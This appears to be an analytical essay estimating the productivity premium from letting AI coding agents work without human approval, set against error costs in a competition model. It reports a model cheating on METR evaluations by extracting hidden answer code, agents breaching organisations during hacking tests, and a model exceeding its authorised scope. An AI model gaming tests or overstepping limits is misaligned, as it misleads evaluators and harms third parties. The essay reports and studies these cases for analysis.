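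Autocomplete raised commits (saved code changes) by 36%, synchronous agents added another 109 percentage points, and asynchronous agents added 34 more. Together they bring commits to about 2.8 times the original level, the 180% gain reported in the study. Without the asynchronous agents, commits would be 2.45 times the original level, so the implied autonomy premium is 0.34/2.45, or 14%. The table repeats this calculation for other kinds of output.

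| Output | With supervised tools (before AI = 1) | With autonomous agents added | Implied autonomy premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10.7 | 17.3 | 62% |
| Files changed | 3.4 | 3.9 | 16% |
| Commits | 2.45 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Pull requests | 1.8 | 2.5 | 41% |
| Projects worked on | 1.4 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Releases | 1.3 | Not measured | Not measured |

The premium is larger for pull requests than for commits because asynchronous agents open pull requests themselves. The study gives no premium figure for releases, the packaged versions that users can install, because these agents could not publish them. The study's often-quoted 30% gain in releases therefore comes entirely from autocomplete and supervised agents.

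A professional team may gain less than these averages suggest. Among the most active quarter of developers, who made about 20 commits a week before adoption, supervised tools raised output by about 83%, and autonomous agents added only another 7% of the original output. The implied premium of autonomous agents over supervised tools is therefore 4% for this group, compared with about 26% for the least active quarter.

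The premiums could be too high, because developers might have made some of the agents' changes themselves, with a supervised agent, if they had not delegated them. They could also be too low, because delegation may have freed developers to do more of their own work, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to supervised agents. The researchers add that the line between the two modes is blurred, since tools such as Claude Code can work in either.

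The study also does not match the definition of switching. A developer who delegates a task to an asynchronous agent stops supervising it while it works, but a person still normally reviews the pull request before it enters the product. For a firm such as Alder, which requires an engineer to approve every merge, the study measures the gain from leaving agents alone between approvals, not the gain from dropping the approval.

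Anthropic reported a 25% increase in pull requests for Claude Code's auto mode, which runs without the user's approvals. This figure is closer to the right comparison, although the busiest developers may have adopted the mode first.

Some studies suggest the premium can be negative. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites work on three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better with a person in the loop than alone. By contrast, *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Both findings can be true if, as in the model by Amin and colleagues, a person becomes a hindrance once the agent is good enough. Neither result includes the time supervision takes, so an agent that performs slightly worse alone could still produce more per week.

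### Which output wins customers

Alder's customer is buying an accounting program, so extra commits and code matter to the contest only to the extent that they lead to a better program, delivered sooner. Demirer and colleagues find that the gains shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing software. With all the tools together, developers change 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases.

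They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with work by people, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two inputs, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human work. Suppose human work stays fixed and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. By the model's formula, even unlimited input can multiply the stage's output by no more than

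(1 − θ)^(−1/3).

If θ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26, so a firm whose agents wrote infinitely more code would get 26% more out of the next stage. If θ is 0.8, the limit is 1.71.

This limit applies while people remain responsible for the next stage, where one of their jobs is approval. In the model, a tool that enters later in the process has a larger effect on the final product because its gains pass through fewer human bottlenecks. Dropping approvals would remove one such bottleneck, so the premium from switching could be larger than the premium from adding more agents upstream of the same reviewers. Other bottlenecks, such as finding out what the customer wants, would remain.

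Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people use the extra software. In four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has broadly increased since mid-2025, but their total usage in the first three months after launch has not. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. Publishing more apps therefore does not seem to bring new apps as a group more users.

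Output may still affect who wins even if total usage is flat. If developers are competing for a fixed amount of attention, they can all produce more without increasing total usage, and one that produces more than its rivals may still gain users at their expense. To test this, researchers would need to compare each developer's output with its share of users.

### A company that outgrew its reviewers

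*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

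Part of this increase may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain was not statistically significant. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

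The study compares AI with no AI, but the company also relaxed its supervision as output grew. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their original number, while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The estimate of 1.46 includes any gain from reviewing less, which He and colleagues deliberately do not separate out.

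We can use these figures to estimate how much output the company could have gained by relaxing review. If people could not have reviewed more pull requests than they did, keeping the share reviewed by people at 89% would have limited the total to about 2.4 times the original level instead of 3.1, so relaxing that standard would have raised output by 31%. Keeping the share with written comments at 39% would have limited the total to about 1.7 times the original level, so relaxing this stricter standard would have raised output by 86%.

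The second limit is plausible because the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month even as the load doubled. But both premiums are upper estimates, because the company could have trained more reviewers or given them more time, and some of the extra pull requests may have been worth little.

Less review did not lead to an obvious rise in errors. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss outages, security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have exempted the safest changes from review first, so later exemptions could be riskier.

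Review time and spending did rise. A pull request written by AI took about 20% longer to get from its first human review to a merge than a similar one by the same author. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to roughly $19 per pull request. Even $856 a month would be a small part of an engineer's salary. The reviewers' time probably costs more, but the study does not estimate that cost.

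*READY or Not* proposes measuring an agent together with its oversight policy, and reporting reliability, oversight burden and operating costs side by side. A firm that took these measurements both with and without approvals would have most of what it needs to calculate its own net premium.

### Trials and surveys of AI against no AI

Randomised trials avoid some problems of observational data, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI tools available in early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI.

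Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. If developers spend the saved time on equally productive work, these estimates imply 22% and 4% more output.

METR considers the new results very weak evidence about the size of the gain and thinks they probably understate it. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

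In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The value of work is closer to what wins a contest than the number of commits is, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR's staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

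*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent outside software development, one that helps administrators manage the rules for who may log in to what. Administrators with the agent were 43% faster and 48% more accurate than those without it. This paper also leaves the relationship between the agent's autonomy and human oversight to future research.

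### The error cost that each gain would justify

The threshold formula can be turned around to give the highest private error cost at which switching still breaks even. If switching multiplies net output by g, a firm level with its rival can afford errors costing up to

L = (gʳ − 1) / (2(gʳ + 1))

of the prize. The table applies this to the measured gains. Its first four rows compare more autonomous with more supervised work. The other rows compare AI with no AI or with the period before AI, so they apply to switching only if the whole gain came from autonomy.

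| Measured gain | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%: commits, most active developers (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 14%: commits, all developers (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| 25%: pull requests in auto mode (Anthropic) | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| 41%: pull requests (Demirer and colleagues) | 4.3% | 8.5% | 16.5% | 34.8% |
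| 22%: output per hour, returning developers (METR) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| 30%: releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 3.3% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| 46%: pull requests, preferred estimate (He and colleagues) | 4.7% | 9.3% | 18.1% | 36.9% |
| 109%: pull requests, raw increase (He and colleagues) | 9.1% | 17.6% | 31.4% | 47.6% |
| 180%: commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 12.6% | 23.7% | 38.7% | 49.4% |

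If the customer is worth $1 million to Alder and r is 1, a premium of 14% would justify up to $33,000 in expected error costs, and a premium of 41% would justify up to $85,000. An agent with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million accident would be too risky in both cases, because its expected error cost would be $100,000.

Uncertainty about productivity matters more when output has a stronger effect on winning (a higher r). Between the smallest and largest gains in the table, the justified cost varies by 12 percentage points at r = 0.5, 23 at r = 1, 37 at r = 2 and 45 at r = 5. At r = 5, the costs justified by the larger gains start to bunch together, because no edge can justify a cost of more than half the prize.

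Reading down a column can be misleading, because the value of r depends on how we measure output. Suppose a set of AI tools multiplies a firm's releases by 1.3 and its commits by 2.8. If r is 2 when we measure releases, the tools multiply the firm's odds by 1.69. When we measure commits instead, r has to be about 0.51 to give the same odds. The justified error cost is then 12.8% of the prize by either measure. A firm that combined the 180% gain in commits with an r estimated from releases would get 38.7%, about three times the correct figure.

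Most of the gains in the table also measure output before subtracting errors. If autonomous agents raise gross output by 30% but one in ten of their tasks is worthless, their net premium over error-free supervised work is 17%. The justified cost at r = 1 then falls from 6.5% to 3.9%, even if no errors need repair.

### Work that only looks supervised or finished

Studies that sort work into supervised and autonomous can count some autonomous work as supervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that newer Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Yet Demirer and colleagues count Claude Code as a supervised tool. If many of its users had already stopped approving actions manually, the measured difference between supervised and autonomous agents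 is probably smaller than the real one.

Even where approval is required, people may give it without checking what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent is more autonomous than its owner's policy suggests if its approvals are only a formality. It recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing them with proposals that contain deliberate errors. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked less when they were short of time or thought little was at stake. One had spot-checked a few functions an agent wrote and had not read the rest of its code.

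Requiring less human approval does not necessarily worsen results. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled. Better models and more experienced users could explain both changes, so this does not show that intervening less caused the improvement.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform, and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It could not check the classifications by hand, and some of the actions may have been simulated. A firm with similar work could require approval only for irreversible actions, so if its agents took 1,000 actions a day, its staff would approve eight. The firm would probably get most of the autonomy premium and avoid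 many of the worst errors, although a reversible mistake can also be expensive if nobody notices it for a month.

It can be as hard to tell whether work is finished as whether it is supervised. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

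| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and the 95% confidence interval for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. A time horizon also does not translate directly into output per week. But a firm that drops approvals and counts every task its agents report as complete would in effect be using the last row. It could believe the premium was large until customers discovered which tasks the agents had not done.

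A direct test of the autonomy premium would randomly split tasks into two groups, use the same agent for both, and require human approval in only one. Researchers would have to follow the work for months, record how carefully people reviewed it, and subtract the time spent finding and fixing errors in both groups.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

Ordinary coding errors may cause little delay, but two groups of incidents in 2026 show that a serious failure can set back a developer's work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. A US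 senator also opened an investigation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

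To express such delays as a fraction of the prize, we need to know how much time is worth in the contest. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a month's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds by about 1.08. If one of two equal laboratories stopped all progress for two weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 49%. This loss would equal 1% of the prize, and a premium of 4% would cover it at r = 1. In Gan's scenario with a weaker reward for speed, the loss would be about 0.1%.

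Neither company stopped all its work, so the delays probably caused a smaller loss than a complete halt of the same length would have. Investigations, lost trust and extra security add to that loss, but harm to the organisations that were attacked counts towards L only if the developer has to pay for it. If switching brought a 20% chance of an incident that lost the developer 1% of the prize, that risk would add only 0.2% of the prize to L.

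Product delays can cause larger losses. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On the same assumptions as before, a laboratory loses about 2% of the prize for each month it falls behind. This delay resulted from the unreliability of agents in general, and Reuters does not connect it with the attack on Hugging Face.

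These cases are a poor basis for an average. The agents were taking security tests instead of doing ordinary work, and the incidents became public because they were serious. None of the cases destroyed a company or caused a catastrophe, but even a small chance of either could outweigh all the delays.

### Estimating decisiveness

The same premium can justify an error cost six or more times as high at r = 5 as at r = 0.5, so a firm needs some estimate of r. If it knows its own output and its rival's in many contests, it can get one from its wins and losses. In the ratio form,

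ln(odds of winning) = a + r × ln(A/B),

where A and B are the two outputs and a represents lasting advantages, such as a well-known name. This is a standard logistic regression, and r is the slope.

Suppose Alder has no lasting advantage, produces 20% more than Birch and wins 60 of 100 similar contracts. Its odds of winning are 1.5, so the estimate of r is ln(1.5)/ln(1.2), or about 2.2. Because chance also affects the number of wins, the 95% confidence interval for Alder's underlying win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, which allows any r from 0.1 to 4.5. At a premium of 30%, the justified error cost could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 27% of the prize.

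Alder would need about 1,900 contracts at that output ratio to estimate r to within half a point either way. If it produced twice as much as Birch, about 220 would be enough, because a larger difference in output makes its effect easier to see. A seller of cheap subscriptions could collect this much data in weeks, but a firm that competes for three large customers a year never could and would have to use evidence from similar markets.

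In a shared market, the firm can estimate r from changes in market share. For example, Alder and Birch start with equal sales. If Alder's output rises by 30% relative to Birch's and the market settles at 55% to 45%, then r is ln(55/45)/ln(1.3), or about 0.8. Comparing changes removes the effect of advantages that stay the same, such as an old brand. However, customers on three-year contracts cannot change suppliers immediately, so an estimate made after six months may be much too low.

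Success can also increase output, which makes estimates of r too high. A firm that wins customers has more money for engineers and AI tools, so its output would rise with its market share even if output had no effect on winning. Random errors in measuring output make estimates of r too low. Counting commits could cause both problems, since a successful firm may write more code for the customers it already has.

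The uneven spread of AI agents can help researchers separate cause from effect. If one firm gets a new agent a few months before its rival for reasons unrelated to demand, such as when an existing software contract expires, researchers can compare the resulting changes in output and in customers. They would have to exclude cases where the agent also changes the price or adds a feature that customers want for its own sake. He and colleagues used differences in when developers adopted AI to estimate its effect on pull requests. A similar study of competing firms that included sales data could estimate both r and the productivity gain from the same events.
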